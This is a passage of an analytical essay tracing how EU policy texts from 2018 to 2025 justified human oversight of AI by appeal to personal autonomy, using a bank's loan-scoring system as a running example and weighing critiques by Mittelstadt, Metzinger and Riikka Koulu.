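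The draft's principle of autonomy did not mention human oversight. The members made oversight one of the draft's ten requirements, under the title "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", where "autonomy" means the autonomy of the system. They discussed the requirement in connection with safety, accuracy, adaptability, privacy, explicability, the rule of law and ethical conformity, and wanted more or earlier human intervention where a system has a larger effect on society. A footnote sorts machines into five levels, from programs with hard-coded behaviour to machines that must understand the rules and conventions of their surroundings. Personal autonomy appears, if at all, in a sentence saying that a user at work, who in the bank is the employee, may deviate from the system's recommendation.

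"Respect for (& Enhancement of) Human Autonomy" was a separate requirement two places further down the alphabetical list. It describes two threats to autonomy, manipulative nudging through extreme personalisation and people's growing willingness to leave choices to search engines, navigation systems and virtual assistants. The group proposed that systems support users' own preferences, limit their own interventions and serve users' wellbeing as they define it. It did not propose human review, which would be an odd remedy, because if a budgeting app nudges a loan applicant towards a larger loan, the sensible response is to change the app.

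The draft's closest equivalent to the bank's reviewer appears in another passage, on democracy, justice and the rule of law. There the group called for "due process by design", meaning a right to a human-centric appeal, review or scrutiny of AI decisions. Four months before the final text, the group had based human review on due process and tied autonomy to consent and choice, so a reader could have accepted the whole draft without believing that oversight exists to protect personal autonomy.

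### The Council of Europe on manipulation

While the expert group was revising its draft, the Council of Europe addressed autonomy in a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, which its Committee of Ministers adopted on 13 February 2019. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with a larger membership.

The ministers warned that machine learning can be used to predict people's choices and to influence their emotions and thoughts, sometimes without their awareness. Finely tuned, personalised persuasion could affect people's "cognitive autonomy" and their right to form opinions and make decisions independently. The ministers also saw this as a danger to democracy, which presupposes that people are independent moral agents.

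The ministers argued thoroughly from autonomy. They asked governments to hold public debates on where acceptable persuasion ends, provide legal guarantees against illegitimate interference, consider protection for data beyond existing privacy law, and teach digital literacy. They also raised the need for oversight of algorithmic tools, by which they meant democratically legitimate supervision of how companies and others design and use them, not human review of outputs. These remedies are reasonable because manipulation can be spread over thousands of messages, each harmless when read alone, and a person who does not notice it will never ask for a review.

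The declaration did not bind the member states. In May 2019, their foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

### What the group changed by April 2019

The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission. The group also met representatives of the member states before it delivered its revised text in March 2019, and the final Guidelines appeared on 8 April. The group cut the principles from five to four, dropping beneficence, and the requirements from ten to seven. It also rewrote nearly all of the draft's text on autonomy and oversight.

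| | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | People interacting with AI "must keep" it | They "must be able to keep" it, and to take part in the democratic process |
| Subordination and coercion | Autonomy means freedom from both | AI should not "unjustifiably" subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd people |
| Opting out | A right of consumers and users, under autonomy | An option to choose human interaction where fundamental rights require it, under transparency |
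| Oversight | A requirement of its own, titled "Governance of AI Autonomy" | Part of the first requirement, together with fundamental rights and human agency |
| When to test more | When the system has more autonomy | When a human can exercise less oversight |

The new list of wrongs, from deception to herding, brings the principle close to the Council of Europe's concerns. The word "unjustifiably" weakens the principle because it implies that some subordination is justified, and the group offered no test for deciding which. The group did discuss conflicts between principles, using the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime but involve surveillance that restricts individual liberty. For such conflicts, it recommended reasoned reflection based on evidence and did not expect the principles alone to provide an answer.

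For the applicant, the most important change is the one to opting out. A general right to refuse AI decisions would have let her decide for herself, but with an option to deal with a human "where needed", someone else decides whether it is needed.

The rule on testing shows how the group's perspective had moved. The machine's independence had been the variable, and the human's control replaced it.

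### "This means securing human oversight"

The group links autonomy to oversight in the middle of its paragraph on respect for human autonomy. It writes that AI should augment and empower human skills, and that the division of functions between humans and AI should "leave meaningful opportunity for human choice". It continues, "This means securing human oversight over work processes in AI systems." The paragraph then turns to working life and the creation of meaningful work.

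With "This means", the group treats oversight as equivalent to a meaningful opportunity for choice. For the bank's employee that is nearly true. If the bank reserves part of the lending process for him, with authority to depart from the score, it has reserved a choice for him. It is not true for the applicant, because the employee makes that choice. To extend the claim to her, the group would have needed a further premise, perhaps that the employee will listen to her reasons and act on them, but the paragraph doesn't supply one. Nor did the group compare oversight with the opt-out in its own draft, which would have given her a choice directly. The inference is therefore defensible for the people who work with a system, but the group merely asserts it for the people it is used to assess. Riikka Koulu, a Finnish legal scholar, made this missing link central to her critique in 2020.

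In the requirement on human agency and oversight, the group restated the connection in weaker terms, writing that oversight "helps ensuring" that AI leaves human autonomy intact and has no other adverse effects. The Commission repeated the clause almost unchanged in its policy paper that day. "Helps" makes this a causal claim, which evidence can confirm or refute, whereas "means" leaves nothing to investigate. A bank that relies on "means" has done its duty once it appoints an employee with the right to overrule the score, but if oversight only helps, the bank has to find out whether the employee ever does overrule it and whether anyone is better off. The mention of other adverse effects also brings back the risks that had justified oversight in the draft.

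Fifty-two people wrote the Guidelines for companies and public bodies, and such a text can hardly prove every step. Members who knew the AI4People model could have supplied the missing argument themselves. It holds that people may delegate to machines only what they can take back, which requires someone to be watching and able to stop the machine. The argument is good, but it protects whoever delegated the task, which in lending is the bank.

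The rest of the requirement is mostly about users. In the part on fundamental rights, the group asks for an impact assessment before development begins and for ways to receive outside feedback. In the part on agency, it asks that users be able to make informed decisions about AI systems, understand them well enough and, where possible, challenge them. Elsewhere the group defines end-users as people who engage with a system "directly or indirectly". An applicant might count as an indirect user, but using one word for both her and the bank's staff hides that they may want different things from the system. The group mentions citizens in the clause on the democratic process and overseers in the sentence about work processes.

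The Guidelines address decision subjects in one sentence. The group wrote that "user autonomy" must be central to how a system functions, and that the key to this is the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This right comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, but the GDPR gives it to the data subject, while the Guidelines describe effects on "users". Legislators had rarely justified such rules by appeal to autonomy. The expert group presented the right as a protection of autonomy, though only as a secondary point, and did not explain how a human decision-maker would give the decision subject more autonomy.

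### Medical principles without medical institutions

The bioethical origin of the principles drew criticism within the year. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued ethical principles or similar statements for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he accepted that they seemed to be converging on something like the four principles of medical ethics. He warned against celebrating this, arguing that AI development lacks the institutions that make those principles effective in medicine.

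He listed four differences between medicine and AI development. Doctors share an aim with their patients, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long professional history with settled norms of good conduct, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold practitioners to account, for example by revoking the licence of a doctor who operates without consent.

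The first gap is a particular problem for autonomy. In a hospital, the person who is supposed to respect the patient's autonomy works for the patient's benefit, whereas the bank's employee works for the bank. Neither his job description nor the Guidelines oblige him to put the applicant's interests first, even if he takes her reasons seriously. Mittelstadt also thought that agreement on a word like autonomy could conceal political and moral disagreement about what it requires. The history of the draft supports his view, since within four months the same group attached the same phrase about self-determination first to a right to opt out and then to oversight of work processes.

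In its draft, the expert group had already conceded that no code of ethics can replace ethical reasoning about particular cases, and it had promised guidance on implementation instead of another list of values. It attached an assessment list to the final Guidelines, tested it with organisations from June to December 2019 and published a revised version, ALTAI, in July 2020. The list addresses Mittelstadt's complaint about missing methods, but it does not make companies accountable to anyone else, because they assess themselves.

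Carissa Véliz, another Oxford philosopher, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019). She recommended that digital ethics adopt medicine's ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy. On this view, digital ethics needs medicine's institutions as well as its principles. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, so the two disagree less about which institutions to build than about how much the principles are worth before those institutions exist.

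### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group, criticized the Guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they appeared. He accused industry of "ethics washing", by which he meant cultivating ethical debates to distract the public and to prevent or delay effective regulation. By his count, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and industry was heavily represented. He called the Guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague. He also called "trustworthy AI" a marketing story because, he argued, only people can be trustworthy.

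Metzinger's most specific complaint concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He and another member had spent months drawing them up. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, the chairman asked him to remove the term "non-negotiable", and other members, many of them from industry, then insisted on deleting "red lines" as well.

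The draft supports parts of this account. Its section on "critical concerns" covers autonomous weapons and citizen scoring, and a note there records that members could not agree on how far these areas raise concerns. The group added that the section might be "shortened, edited, or updated". In the final Guidelines, the section comes after the assessment list, under a heading that mentions AI's opportunities before the concerns. The draft also contains commercial language of the kind Metzinger disliked, including a plan to use ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI". None of this establishes who wanted the deletions or why, and the main evidence on those points is Metzinger's word.

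One of the dropped red lines, a ban on AI that nobody can understand and control, would have made human control a condition for using any system. Under the final Guidelines, an organisation that can exercise little oversight may still use a system, but should test it more and govern it more strictly.

Defenders replied that the Guidelines were never meant to replace law. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had written in its draft that they were neither a substitute for regulation nor a deterrent to it. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the group called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, so at least one red line returned in a document about law. Floridi defended the Guidelines in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a clear benchmark for responsible development. Even Metzinger, despite his anger, called them the best in the world on the subject.

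Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, took a position in between. In *Laying down the law on AI*, it supports the values and objectives of the Guidelines but insists that a voluntary framework "can only be a first step" and that the EU must go on to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU did legislate five years later, which counts against the strongest form of Metzinger's charge, that ethics would keep regulation away, but not against his complaint about the text. Of the measures the group considered, companies could have lost customers for their automated services under a right to opt out, and whole products under a ban. Human oversight lets them keep selling the product, though they must pay someone to oversee it.

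## 2019–2026: Human-centric AI in EU policy

The Guidelines expressed only the expert group's views. On the day they appeared, the European Commission took up most of their content in its communication *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. A communication is not binding either, but the Commission uses it to tell Parliament and the member states what it intends to do.

The phrase "human-centric AI" has recurred in EU policy ever since, and the expert group's autonomy rationale appeared with it in plans for legislation. EU institutions use the phrase in at least three ways, but only one directly implies that a person should oversee a machine.

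### Welfare, design and authority

The European Commission traced human-centric AI to its own strategy of April 2018, which put people at the centre of AI development. In 2019 it described AI as a tool that should serve people "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", through better healthcare, safer cars and more efficient farming, for example. In this sense, human-centric AI is a means to human *welfare*, judged by what it does for people. The bank's scoring system would qualify, even without a human reviewer, if it made loans cheaper and left fewer borrowers with debts they could not repay.

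In engineering, human-centred *design* has a different meaning: engineers study the people who will use a system, test early versions with them and revise the system accordingly. The 2019 communication comes close to this in recommending that developers make AI accessible to people with disabilities and consult the people a system may affect.

Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, read the AI Act as a call for human-centred AI and want research on human-computer interaction to guide how companies apply it. They warn against designing for perfectly rational users. Large amounts of information may persuade people to approve a result without checking it, and a feeling of control can change how risky a system seems to them. A bank that followed their advice would study how its employees read files and then perhaps show them the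 three facts that most affected a score instead of forty. But the same methods could also produce a fully automated lending app that is easy to use but whose refusals nobody can reverse.

"Human-centric" can also mean that people have *authority* over machines, so they decide whether and how to use a system and can overrule it. This meaning does imply oversight, because people have little authority over a system they can neither monitor nor stop. A bank could satisfy this meaning and fail the other two. For example, an employee might have full power to overturn any decision, while the system steers applicants towards expensive loans they do not need and shows him only a number, without reasons.

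Good design, human authority and welfare can support one another. Calero Valdez and colleagues hold that people can oversee a system only to the extent that they perceive, understand and can predict how it processes information, so good design helps people use their authority. That authority improves welfare if the person who overrules the system is right more often than wrong. Both links are empirical, and any argument from "AI should serve people" to "a person should review refused loans" depends on them.

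### The White Paper of February 2020

Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, announced in July 2019 that she would regulate AI within 100 days of taking office. On day 80 the Commission published a white paper. Kayser-Bril, writing for the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, pointed out that a white paper is a set of options for legislation.

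The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists human oversight among the possible legal requirements for high-risk AI. The passage opens with the 2019 sentence that oversight helps protect human autonomy. The Commission then adds that AI can be trustworthy, ethical and human-centric only if people are suitably involved in high-risk applications.

That claim is much stronger because it makes human involvement indispensable, not just helpful. It is true almost by definition if "human-centric" refers to authority. If the term refers to welfare, the claim is a factual one for which the Commission gave no evidence, and an accurate automated lender might be a counterexample.

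The Commission gave four examples of what oversight could look like:

- Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits.
- A system may reject a credit card application at once, but human review must be possible afterwards.
- Someone can stop a driverless car while it is operating.
- Designers build limits into the car, so that it stops by itself when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

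The credit card example is very close to the refused loan. Review after refusal puts the burden on the applicant, who has to know she can ask for it. The Commission did not explain why a benefits claimant should get a human decision from the start but a card applicant should not. It did say that the type of oversight should depend on a system's intended use and its effects on people, and losing a benefit is usually worse than not getting a card.

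The self-stopping car is an example of human oversight only in a very broad sense. Nobody is watching when fog comes down, and the only human involvement was an engineer's work months earlier. The limit may protect passengers very well, but it does little for their self-determination.

The White Paper rarely mentions autonomy elsewhere. The Commission listed rights that AI might breach, including free expression, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and a fair trial, but did not include autonomy. It also had a more practical reason to legislate, whatever its view of autonomy. More than 350 organisations had tested the expert group's assessment list in 2019, and their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover human oversight.

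The proposed requirement was also narrower than the moral argument for it, because it applied only to high-risk AI. Uses that affect workers' rights would always count as high-risk, but the Commission said only that it could consider further uses affecting consumer rights. This left open whether the requirement would cover consumer lending, despite the credit card example.

### The self-assessment list of July 2020

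The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) revises the checklist from the Guidelines and draws on fifty in-depth interviews with companies. A disclaimer states that the list reflects the group's opinion, not an official position of the Commission. The members did not guarantee that a system assessed with the list would meet the requirements.

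*Human Agency and Oversight*, an entry in the TAILOR research network's handbook, describes the human-centric approach as protecting rights and dignity by keeping a "human-in-the-loop", which is the authority meaning. It counts 19 questions under the requirement on agency and oversight, of which the expert group placed 14 in a part on agency and autonomy and five in a part on oversight.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether people know that an algorithm produced a decision, whether they might mistake a machine for a human, and whether a system could manipulate them or cause attachment or addiction. Most of its autonomy questions do not concern reviewers. The group also distinguishes "end-users" from "subjects", the people a decision affects. In the loan case, the employee is the end-user and the applicant is the subject.

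The group explicitly says that a system may affect "human autonomy" by leading end-users to rely on it too much or by interfering with their decisions in some other unintended way. Both threats concern the employee. If he approves every score out of habit, the group treats his automation bias as a possible loss of his own autonomy. The applicant comes up in the list's questions about being informed and not being manipulated.

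Over-reliance on AI complicates the autonomy rationale for human oversight. Human overseers are meant to protect autonomy, but when they rely too heavily on AI, their own autonomy is under threat. Adding a second employee with the same habit would not help.

In the part on oversight, the group asks which of the three arrangements is in place, whether overseers have had specific training, and whether there is a stop button. It also asks about ways to detect and respond to adverse effects on end-users or subjects, and about special measures for self-learning systems. None of the five questions covers how often an overseer changes an outcome or whether the applicant can reach the overseer, so a bank could truthfully report that it has a trained reviewer even if that reviewer has never reversed a refusal.

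### Parliament and "human-controlled" AI

On 20 October 2020, Parliament voted by 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a regulation on the ethics of AI. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), one principle of that regulation should be "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled" AI. The members apparently did not think that "human-centric" already covered control, since they also included "human-controlled".

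The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) contains the motion that the Legal Affairs Committee sent to the plenary. The committee wanted the new rules to respect the individual's dignity, autonomy and self-determination, and to guarantee that technologies "serve people and not replace or decide for them". It is not obvious whether "decide for" covers only choices that belong to the person, as when a budgeting app picks a loan for its user, or also decisions about a person that were never hers to make, as when a bank's scoring system decides on her loan application.

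Members later weakened the demand for human control. Statewatch's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission* quotes an early version under which people could retrieve human control of any AI system "at any time". Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists an amendment that limited this to high-risk systems and replaced "at any time" with "when needed". The committee's motion contains both changes. As with the Guidelines' option to deal with a human, the applicant would not judge when human control was needed.

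The committee was nevertheless more specific than the Commission about what people affected by AI should get. The European Parliament report stresses the "asymmetry" between those who employ AI and those subject to it. Consumers should learn how to reach a human with decision-making powers, and how to check, contest and correct a system's decisions. Job applicants should receive written notice when an employer uses AI in recruitment and learn how to request a human review that could reverse the decision.

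These rights would let the loan applicant find the employee and argue with him, which is closer to self-determination than a second review of her file without her involvement. But the committee introduced the consumer rights by observing that consumer trust is essential for these technologies, and did not appeal to autonomy there.

### The 2022 declaration and the 2025 code of practice

The presidents of Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles on 15 December 2022. It is a political commitment and creates no rights enforceable in court. Its opening chapter is about putting people at the centre of the digital transformation, and its passage on AI repeats that AI should be a tool for increasing human well-being.

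That passage belongs to a chapter on freedom of choice, which would have been a natural place to justify oversight by autonomy. The institutions promise there that nobody will use AI to pre-empt people's choices about health, education, employment or private life, but they do not mention a reviewer as part of that promise. They promise human supervision in a separate clause about adequate data, discrimination, and outcomes that affect safety and fundamental rights. The Declaration thus places autonomy and oversight close together without deriving one from the other.

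The supervision clause covers "all outcomes" of that kind, which is broader than the White Paper's high-risk category. An analyst might satisfy it by checking a year of refusals for discrimination, without reading the applicant's file. The Declaration is firmer about work, where the institutions promise human oversight of important decisions affecting workers. If the bank used an algorithm to decide promotions, its employee would have a clearer promise of a human decision than the loan applicants whose cases he reviews.

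In July 2025, independent experts completed a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and the Commission endorsed it the following month. One of its objectives, taken from the AI Act, is to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI. The experts ask developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This risk directly concerns human authority over machines, but the experts' reason for addressing it is large-scale safety. The code would not give a loan applicant a human reviewer, even if her bank had built its system on one of these models.

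### Is the term too vague?

Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, an assessment for the German think tank cep, found the Guidelines too general and vague to implement directly. They agreed that humans should oversee AI and be able to override it, but noted that the expert group had not defined how much discretion those humans should have. They also found "societal well-being" unclear. If AI conducts fairer job interviews than human resources managers do, but some of those managers lose their jobs, it is hard to say whether society is better off, and so whether that AI is human-centric in the welfare sense.

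The same two authors defended the choice of "human-centric", arguing that it follows logically from EU values, which place humans at the centre of the European project. They thought that the seven requirements gave later, more precise guidelines a comprehensive framework. The European Commission defended general wording by arguing that an application that suggests an unsuitable book needs less stringent supervision than one that might misdiagnose cancer.

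This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, since sectoral rules can supply the missing detail, but it does not address ambiguity. When the White Paper moves from human-centric AI to the need for human involvement, more detail about either would not show which meaning the Commission had in mind. The Commission would have to say whether it meant welfare, good design or authority, and then argue for oversight on that basis.

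### Trust and uptake

Another objection is that the term serves to sell AI. In 2019, the European Commission itself called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" that helps the public to accept the technology and establishes "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". In the White Paper, it set out to promote the uptake of AI and address its risks, and named lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use. Kayser-Bril judged that the Commission's programme "fails to seriously appreciate the risks". Uptake has remained a priority. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the Commission encouraged organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, while weighing the benefits against the risks.

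Defenders can reply that the two objectives are compatible. The Commission said that AI should put people at its centre and thus be worthy of trust, so people are supposed to accept AI because it deserves their trust. People who refuse a reliable diagnostic tool out of unfounded fear also lose its benefits. Gasparotti and Hoffmann expected the emphasis on trustworthiness to make acceptance easier, and did not treat this as a fault.

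The reply holds as long as the measures that reassure people also protect them. Human oversight can reassure people without protecting them. Someone whose application a bank refuses may feel better knowing that an employee can review the decision, even if he never changes one. If the bank discovered that he never does, publishing this would reduce trust, and keeping quiet would leave applicants unprotected. A policy that aims at both trust and protection needs a rule for such cases, and the term "human-centric" does not provide one.

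### Which humans?

Putting "the human" at the centre implies that people have a single interest. In bank lending, for example, a lower credit threshold would help the applicant but might raise interest rates for other borrowers. The bank's employee may want interesting work, while its owners may want fewer employees. All of them are human, so the term does not determine whose interest should prevail. Riikka Koulu's 2020 critique that actual people are missing from the EU's texts is based on a related concern.

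EU institutions acknowledged some of these conflicts. In 2019, the European Commission accepted that trade-offs between the requirements are often unavoidable, and asked organisations to address them rationally and account for them. In the White Paper, it called the involvement of the social partners, meaning employers and trade unions, crucial to a human-centred approach at work. The expert group's distinction between end-users and subjects and Parliament's remark about asymmetry are further evidence that the drafters recognised that more than one person is involved.

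These are mostly procedures for handling a conflict, and they depend on who takes part. Gasparotti and Hoffmann doubted that developers could involve everyone affected in the design process. They proposed that developers at least tell the public how they resolved a clash between ethical principles, which they thought would not burden companies heavily. A bank that followed this advice would have to disclose, for instance, that it had accepted more mistaken refusals in exchange for lower interest rates. The applicant would still have no loan, but she could object to the policy as well as to her own refusal.

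### Animals and the environment

Putting humans at the centre presumably gives other beings less weight. The philosophers Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse have criticised AI ethics for rarely mentioning animals, although AI affects them, for example in factory farming. A system that increases a dairy herd's milk yield could be human-centric in all three senses, whatever its effect on the cows, if it makes milk cheaper, is easy to use, and lets the farmer switch it off at any time.

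The European Commission wrote in 2019 that trustworthy AI should take account of its impact on the environment and "other sentient beings". In the next sentence, however, it explained that all humans, including future generations, should benefit from biodiversity and a habitable environment, which values nature for what it does for people. In the White Paper, the Commission asked for attention to environmental effects throughout a system's lifetime, including the energy used to train an algorithm, and Parliament made environmental sustainability a separate principle.

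The charge of neglect is too strong for the environment but largely right for animals, which are mentioned only in a phrase and given no specific safeguard. The autonomy rationale could not supply one, because it concerns people's capacity to govern their own lives.

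## 2020: Riikka Koulu's critique of the EU documents

In April 2020, two months after the Commission's White Paper, the Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu published *Human Control over Automation*, the most direct critique of the autonomy rationale. Koulu asks why EU policymakers rely on human oversight when decades of research show that people supervise machines poorly. She tentatively answers that having a human overseer makes automated decisions legitimate, whether or not that person can control the system. Her second article, published that December, examines oversight as a legal procedure in courts and public offices.

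### Working backwards from the remedy

Koulu's method, "What's the Problem Represented to be?", comes from Carol Bacchi, a political scientist at the University of Adelaide. Bacchi argues that a policy contains its own implicit account of the problem, because what someone proposes to change shows what they think is wrong. Most people instead think of a policy as a response to a problem that was already there.

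A government that wants to reduce mistaken loan refusals could train bank employees, which treats the problem as a lack of skill. It could also make banks publish their scoring formulas, which treats the problem as secrecy, or break up the largest lenders, which treats it as market power.

An analyst therefore starts from the remedy and works backwards. According to Bacchi (2021), in *Introducing “What’s the Problem Represented to be?”*, she first identifies the problem that a specific policy represents, then finds the deep-seated assumptions behind it. She then looks for what the policy leaves out and for other ways to see the problem, and finally questions her own account in the same way.

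Koulu applied the method to the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018, the expert group's Guidelines of April 2019 and the Commission's communication on human-centric AI, published the same day as the Guidelines. She started with the remedy, human oversight, and asked what would have to be wrong with AI for oversight to fix it.

### What the three texts assume

The Commission's 2018 strategy names lack of trust and lack of accountability as the problems. The expert group adds that mistrust could slow the uptake of AI. But when Koulu works backwards from oversight, she finds that the threat is to human autonomy. The Guidelines say that oversight helps ensure that AI does not undermine autonomy, which implies that AI might do so without oversight.

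The Guidelines support this finding well, but the other two texts Koulu read add little independent support. By her own account, the strategy is about trust, and the Commission took its communication's passage on oversight almost word for word from the expert group.

Koulu also finds that the drafters attribute the threat to the technology rather than to the companies that build or use it. Much of her evidence comes from the documents' grammar. In the strategy, AI systems "display intelligent behaviour" and AI technologies "require data to improve their performance", where the Commission could have written that developers choose techniques that need data. In the Guidelines, AI systems may manipulate, deceive and herd people. Koulu compares the effect to a tidal wave, which arrives from outside and lets people choose only how to brace for it.

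The grammar is weaker evidence than she suggests, because people can say that a lift got stuck without excusing the firm that maintains it. One sentence she quotes from the Guidelines also refers to AI systems "and the human beings behind them", who have to be worthy of trust.

Her evidence about legal remedies is stronger. The Commission's strategy covers product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but not competition law, tax law, or administrative and court procedure. Product liability holds manufacturers responsible, which somewhat weakens her claim that companies are overlooked. But it applies to defective products, and the scoring system that refused the repair-shop loan may be working as intended. If the applicant's main problem is that the three banks controlling lending in her region all buy the same score, competition law would help her more than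 an overseer would.

Koulu also finds that people appear in the texts only as abstractions. The drafters refer to a human in control and a human whose autonomy is at risk, but do not say what expertise the person in control needs, when they should intervene or whether they can do the job. The law that applies depends on the setting, so it's hard to say what powers an overseer has without knowing where and for whom the overseer works. She adds that it may be unfair to make the nearest operator responsible for ethical AI.

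The guidelines' abstraction is a serious problem for the autonomy rationale because it hides the fact that the argument lacks a step connecting the employee's autonomy to the applicant's. Guidelines for every industry have to be somewhat abstract, though, and the expert group did attach a checklist on which an organisation must identify its overseer.

### The Fitts list and the ironies of automation

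Finally, Koulu finds that the drafters left out what researchers had learned about people who supervise machines. She traces that research to 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included eleven statements about which tasks suit people and which suit machines. According to these statements, people were better at perception, judgment, improvisation and long-term memory, while machines were better at speed, power, computation, repetition, short-term memory and doing several things at once. Engineers call the statements the Fitts list, or HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at".

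The list was meant to help planners divide up work, and Koulu considers it adequate for its time. Later researchers criticised it as static and incomplete, partly because it leaves out the organisation around the machine and how people and machines complement each other. It remains an intuitive way to think about the bank, where the system calculates and the employee handles what requires judgment.

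Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" shows what can go wrong with that division. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People do both badly. They get bored, trust the machine too much or stop noticing alarms that go off too often. In Bainbridge's words, removing the easy part of a task "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult".

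Before the bank bought its scoring system, the employee might have assessed thirty applications a day, most of them straightforward, and learned from them what an ordinary small business looks like on paper. Now he sees two disputed refusals a week. These are the hardest cases, and he no longer does the routine work that would have prepared him for them.

Koulu concludes that the practical scope for human control is "relatively narrow". Much of the research she cites comes from aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, where an operator may have seconds to react. The bank's employee has several days to review a file, so boredom and slow reactions matter less, although he may still trust the score too much. Experiments with reviewers of algorithmic decisions, most of them later than Koulu's articles, are better evidence about people in his position.

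Koulu also argues that the EU texts revive the Fitts list's sharp division between human and machine. The Guidelines use the list's vocabulary when they mention the "allocation of functions between humans and AI systems". But the preceding sentence says that AI should "augment, complement and empower" human skills, which is closer to the collaborative approach she prefers. In its 2019 communication, the Commission also announced funding for research on human-machine interaction.

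The EU institutions also knew that people can rely too much on automated systems, a problem the Commission had raised as early as 1992. Koulu was right about a gap in the texts she read, but less than three months after her first article, the expert group included a question about over-reliance in its revised checklist. The AI Act later named automation bias explicitly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how the Act divides responsibility for the problem between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them.

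### The overseer as a source of legitimacy

If people supervise machines badly, policymakers who rely on human oversight may be wrong about what overseers can achieve, or oversight may have a purpose other than control. Koulu leans towards the second explanation and bases it on the legal understanding of decisions.

The law recognises only humans, and organisations that it treats as persons, as capable of making decisions. Lawyers therefore look for the justification of a decision in the person who made it, even if it really came from an office routine that no individual controlled. A fully automated decision has no such person. Adding a human overseer supplies one, so the decision again looks like the kind that lawyers know how to justify, even if the overseer cannot control the system. Koulu concludes that the policy documents "use human control to justify the increase of automation".

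Koulu puts much of this as a question or a suggestion, and others noticed the pattern before her. She cites David Mindell's history of the Apollo programme, in which keeping astronauts visibly in command was both an engineering philosophy and a way to distinguish American heroes from a supposedly over-automated Soviet enemy. Bainbridge, too, expected people to stay involved with automated systems partly because the public "will not accept high-risk systems with no human component".

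Oversight also has a political advantage, because legislators can create a right to it, and engineers can build it into software, without a debate about who should hold power over whom. A bank that appoints a reviewer does not have to discuss whether it should score people at all. Koulu, writing while the Commission was preparing legislation, warned that the debate would narrow once oversight became a legal concept, because lawyers would then argue about how to apply the requirement and rarely about whether it makes sense.

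### Oversight as procedure

In *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (2020), Koulu turns to decisions by courts and public authorities. Human oversight suits these institutions because human officials already carry out their procedures. Computer logs also make it easy to verify that an official took part. But a benefits office's log can show that an official approved a refusal after forty seconds without showing whether she thought about it. Koulu fears that oversight will become "an empty procedural shell", valued for its own sake and used to justify automation without protecting anyone's rights.

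The Commission's White Paper listed several forms of oversight, but Koulu found little in it about how the system and the overseer must interact for oversight to provide meaningful protection. She argues that answering this first requires knowing what human decision-makers contribute.

Part of their contribution is discretion, the freedom to fit a decision to the case. Discretion can become arbitrary, so the law makes judges personally responsible, requires them to work in public and punishes abuse. But the law also protects their independence, because discretion lets them deal sensibly with cases that no legislator foresaw. Suppose a rule stops a man's benefits because he missed an appointment while in hospital. An official with discretion can excuse him, which a program with no field for hospital stays cannot do.

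Koulu calls the other part the encounter. People who go to court expect to meet someone who listens to them, and written reasons show that the judge considered what they said. Research on procedural justice suggests that being able to speak one's mind matters to people apart from written reasons.

Automation moves discretion from officials to the people who design the system. For example, the designer of a benefits system decides in advance whether it will have a field for hospital stays, and the official who uses it must work with that choice. Making the official an overseer does not return the discretion, and Koulu thinks it may even speed up the loss if the official only approves results.

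Koulu supports this with a 1974 study of computers in government by Kenneth Laudon. He found that reformers of the 1960s and 1970s welcomed computers as a way to make administration rational without a fight over political goals. New systems tended to bring cost savings, central control and surveillance of staff when an outside authority set their aims, but better-quality work when the organisation set its own. This evidence suggests that the man in hospital needs to be protected at the stage when someone decides what the system is for.

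Koulu acknowledges that internal guidelines limited officials' discretion long before computers did, and that courts and agencies decide many routine cases by standard formulas, so, in her words, "the human is already out of the loop". Discretion and encounter matter most in exceptional cases. An authority that wanted meaningful oversight could therefore give its staff time for those cases instead of asking them to confirm thousands of ordinary ones.

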